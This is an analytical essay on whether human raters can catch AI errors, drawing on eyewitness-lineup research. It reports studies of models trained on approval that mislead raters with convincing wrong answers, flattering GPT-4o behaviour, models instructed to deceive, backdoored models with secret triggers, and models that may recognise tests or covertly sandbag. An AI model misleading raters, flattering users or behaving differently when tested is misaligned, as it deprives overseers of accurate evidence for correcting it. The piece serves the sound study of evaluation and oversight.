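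Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. They approved more wrong answers to reading questions with 100% confidence. For programs, the increase was mainly in approvals with 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that hard programs often contain bugs. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the task, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. Raters didn't try less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on each program after the training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

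The study already used several protections that eyewitness researchers recommend. Raters didn't know which version of the model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and gave their confidence with each verdict. But they judged each output without decoys, and on reading questions they saw the model's argument from the start. A staged reveal might have helped there, but not with the programs, which came without an argument to hide. Decoys drawn from the trained model's other mistakes would have caught some of the false approvals but wouldn't have helped raters find the bugs.

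### What a failed replication changes

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that faults in the training probably caused much of the effect. The training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and it also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The score that stood in for approval was computed without the stories, so it couldn't measure whether an answer was correct. When the model had no way to work out the answer either, it could improve its score only by becoming more convincing.

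Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs, which used Chatbot Arena votes, with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, correctness stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the score rose. They report that Wen's group defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters with little time can't check a long article either. That seems a fair defence of scoring answers without the story. Hiding most of the story from the model is harder to defend, because a developer would normally want the model to have what it needs to answer.

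The false-approval rates still measure how people judged those outputs. They show that outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct, but they don't show how much ordinary training causes this. The replication can't show this either, because it included no human raters. Its improved model still got 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how often raters would approve those answers.

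Other evidence suggests the problem isn't confined to faulty experiments. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from ordinary users has produced misleading models in practice, but they doubt that Wen's experiment reveals much about whether, or how far, standard training on paid raters' feedback teaches models to mislead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric and unverified claims. These cases show models becoming more pleasing or less careful with the truth, but they don't measure how often raters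 approve wrong answers.

### How approval selects convincing mistakes

Training selects an AI system's outputs for raters' approval, whereas a suspect can't change his face to fit a witness's memory. Police do sometimes select a suspect because his face fits, as they did when they found Michael McAlister through a sketch, but they searched only once, for one witness. Training repeats the selection many thousands of times.

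An example shows how this makes raters less accurate even if no single output becomes more persuasive. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and raters approve 80% of those. Half of the wrong outputs are clumsy and fool raters 10% of the time. The other half are polished and fool them 50% of the time, so raters approve 30% of the wrong outputs overall. Now suppose training changes the model's mix of outputs to match the mix that raters approved. Five-sixths of the wrong outputs will then be polished, and raters will approve 43% of the wrong outputs.

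| | Before training | After, if raters approve 80% of right outputs | After, if raters approve only 30% of right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approve | 30% | 43% | 43% |

In the last column, raters can't tell right from wrong, so training doesn't make the model more accurate. This resembles Wen's reading experiment, where answers were scored with no way to check them against the story. The middle column resembles the repaired version of that experiment, in which correctness rose. But the false-approval rate rises equally in both columns, so a developer can't infer from a model's improved accuracy that raters catch its mistakes as reliably as before.

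Decoys that have gone through the same selection as the output being rated keep a polished wrong output from standing out. But they can't bring back the clumsy mistakes that raters used to catch, and catching those mistakes accounted for a large part of the raters' measured accuracy.

### Influence that developers can optimise

Officers who influence a witness usually do so by accident. Blinding also works against deliberate influence, since an officer can't steer a witness towards a suspect they can't identify, and it works the same way on the staff who run a rating project. But the output being rated can itself influence raters, and hiding its author's name doesn't make it less persuasive.

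A developer can also increase that influence on purpose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models discuss political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. When the researchers chose each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, models that anyone can download and modify moved people's views by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. For leading commercial models, the gain was about 0.6 points.

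Ordinary development sometimes had a larger effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Whatever OpenAI changed between the versions caused these differences, whether or not it was trying to make the model persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in political opinions, so we can't convert their results into false-approval rates. But they found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. If raters respond similarly, chatting with the model under test is riskier than reading its answer.

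### Raters who get their evidence from the model

Witnesses have all their evidence before anyone asks them to identify someone, whereas raters often get much of theirs from the output they are judging. Wen's raters had little chance to collect their own. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but raters had only three minutes. Groups of three to five people, working without time limits, had produced the answer key for the same questions. More time might therefore have protected the raters better than any change to the procedure.

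More time is less useful when raters don't know enough to check the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were right. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The approval rates below follow from the published accuracy figures.

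| What people saw with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% | 0.19 |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 0.46 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.58 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only weakly support this. The full reasoning produced the same overall accuracy (60.4%), and even the one-sided argument increased approval of right answers more than of wrong ones. With groups this small, chance could explain most of these differences. The arguments for and against do have the lowest false-approval rate, which fits the results of the debate experiments. But even the best $d'$ in the table is too low for a developer to rely on these people's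 verdicts.

Raters who depend on a model for their evidence may also not notice that it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the always-right chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%.

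This is awkward for a protocol that withholds feedback. Training raters with feedback before the project gives them some of the benefit. But Jones's participants learned from feedback how far to trust one particular adviser. They were no more likely to accept its arguments when they were true, except on questions where they were already very confident. In a blinded project, raters can't use a model's track record because they don't know which outputs it wrote. Feedback during training therefore has to teach them how to find errors.

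### Unintended persuasion and deliberate deception

A model can mislead raters without aiming to deceive them, because its training favoured convincing outputs. Deliberate deception, in which a model gives a false answer in order to make someone believe it, is a different problem, and a check for one may miss the other.

Wen's experiment is evidence about unintended persuasion, since nobody asked the models to mislead anyone. Jones's experiment is about deliberate deception, although the researchers ordered it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) also tested deception ordered by researchers, using a quiz with a cash reward for right answers. People got 70.2% right alone, 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders arguing for the wrong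 answer, who were paid for each success, lowered accuracy only to 62.4%.

Even so, people rejected most of Claude's wrong answers, and they became more resistant over the ten questions. People who stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Jones's participants found it harder to recognise bad advice without feedback. This may be because they knew less about their questions, since they initially got only about half right, which is no better than chance. The difference suggests that deception is most dangerous on questions where raters know least.

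These experiments show how people respond to a model that tries to deceive them, but not how often a model would try without being instructed to. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models, some trained on people's preferences and some not, and found no significant difference in how often they deliberately faked answers. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that training for approval regularly makes models deceive intentionally.

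Persuasive outputs can also contain more falsehoods even if the falsehoods aren't what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model didn't become significantly more persuasive. They suspect that inaccuracy is mostly a by-product of packing in more claims.

Wen's group also tried to detect misleading outputs with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that earlier researchers had trained to write flawed programs after a secret trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. So a developer who tests for deliberate deception and finds none hasn't shown that raters won't be misled.

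Raters also can't tell whether a model is making an honest error or deliberately misleading them. After talking to the chatbot that was always wrong, Jones's participants rated the two explanations about equally likely (5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for deliberate misleading, on a seven-point scale). Raters' comments can help locate a fault, but a designer shouldn't use them to judge whether the model intended it.

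### Protocols that become targets

The police can use the same lineup procedure for years because suspects don't adapt to it. But when a developer uses ratings to train a model, any weakness in the rating protocol affects what the model learns. The training behind Wen's programs, for example, rewarded passing two simple official tests, and afterwards the model's wrong programs also tended to pass simple tests that the raters had written themselves. One wrong program passed all of a rater's tests but only 27% of the official ones. The raters' tests weren't used in training, but they were predictable enough that the training had in effect covered them.

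A rating protocol can become outdated even when training works well. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs, and raters catch 90 of them. The developer trains the model on their verdicts. The errors that raters can catch fall from 90 to 9, while the 10 that they miss remain. The model now makes 19 errors instead of 100, but raters catch only 9 of the 19, or 47%. If the developer still assumes a catch rate of 90%, it will infer from the 9 caught errors that raters missed only one.

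The developer could change the protocol regularly, so that training can't fit any one version. This helps with raters' specific habits, such as always testing a program with small numbers, but probably helps less with weaknesses that most people share. Neither of the stand-ins in Wen's reading experiment had learned from the 35 raters who took part, yet those raters still became worse at catching errors.

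### Models that recognise tests

A suspect in a live lineup knows he is in one, but he can't change his face. A model that detects a test could produce different outputs than it does in ordinary use. The raters might then judge every output correctly and still give the developer a false picture of the model.

Developers can't rule out that a model will give human raters unusually good work during a test, although the evidence here doesn't show that any model has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which the model writes in its reasoning about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also cautions that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and advises reading its results alongside its findings on whether the model detects that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication about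 AI, quotes the card on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. If the model tried to do so covertly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

This problem affects outputs that a model writes for the test, but not stored outputs that serve as known-answer items, because a finished program can't respond to whoever reads it. A designer can still use stored items to measure raters' accuracy, but the measured quality of the model may not carry over.

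A model that intends to deceive has a reason to behave well when it recognises a test, whereas an unintended habit of writing convincing mistakes should appear in both tests and ordinary use. The best precaution is to test outputs taken from real use, with users' permission and private details removed. If that isn't possible, experts can compare the error rates in a random sample of test outputs and a random sample from real use on similar questions. As in the lineup experiments, 214 outputs of each kind would usually be enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%.

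### Which remedies address the cause

The most direct remedy is to reward models for correctness instead of approval. Wen and colleagues tested this as a control, training models only on the correct answers to the reading questions and on the full set of tests for each program. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than they had after training for approval. For programs, raters' confidence also better predicted whether their judgments were right. For reading questions, the training did not improve the model's explanations, so raters often found them unconvincing and answered "unsure".

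The programming experiments show how thorough the checks need to be. The original training rewarded programs for their results on the two simplest tests, while the control used all the tests, an average of 34 per problem. A developer who verifies outcomes with only a few easy tests may therefore create the problem that verification was supposed to solve. For legal advice or a research plan, no complete set of tests exists and the true outcome may take months to appear, so the developer can verify only a sample. The developer should use that sample to measure the raters' accuracy as well as to train the model.

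Giving raters independent evidence helps only if it differs from what the model's training already covered. The students in Wen's study ran their own tests and still missed more bugs after the model was trained. A faulty program would be less likely to pass tests that a specialist wrote and that were never used in training. For written answers, raters can search the original sources themselves if they have enough time to read them.

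Known-answer items should include recent errors by the newest model, since a high catch rate on an older model's errors may no longer apply. Errors invented by researchers are also a doubtful substitute. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The planted errors hadn't been selected for approval, so experts might catch even fewer of the errors that survive that selection. Even when the experts noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged. Designers should therefore record separately whether raters notice an error and whether it changes their verdict.

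To find the newest model's errors, experts can thoroughly check a random sample of its outputs, including some that raters have approved. If 5% of the outputs are wrong, experts will need to check about 2,000 to find 100 errors. When the outputs are programs, automatic tests can reduce the work. Errors that raters have caught can't replace the random sample, because they leave out the errors that raters miss.

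A developer should also keep at least one rating protocol out of training. That protocol shouldn't be used to decide which version of a model to release, because choosing the version with the highest approval is another form of selection. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good versions, each with a true approval rate of 60%, using 500 ratings per version. Luck alone will make the best-looking version appear about 4 percentage points better than it is. If the versions differ in how convincing their mistakes are, the choice will also favour those with more convincing mistakes. The developer can then measure the chosen version again with the protocol it kept aside.

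Some of the verdicts in that final measurement should come from a different kind of check, such as tests not used in training, outcomes in real use, or specialists without a time limit, because even new raters may share the weaknesses that the training has exploited. If those checks reject many outputs that raters approved with high confidence, the developer should stop training on the raters' approval until it knows what the raters are missing.
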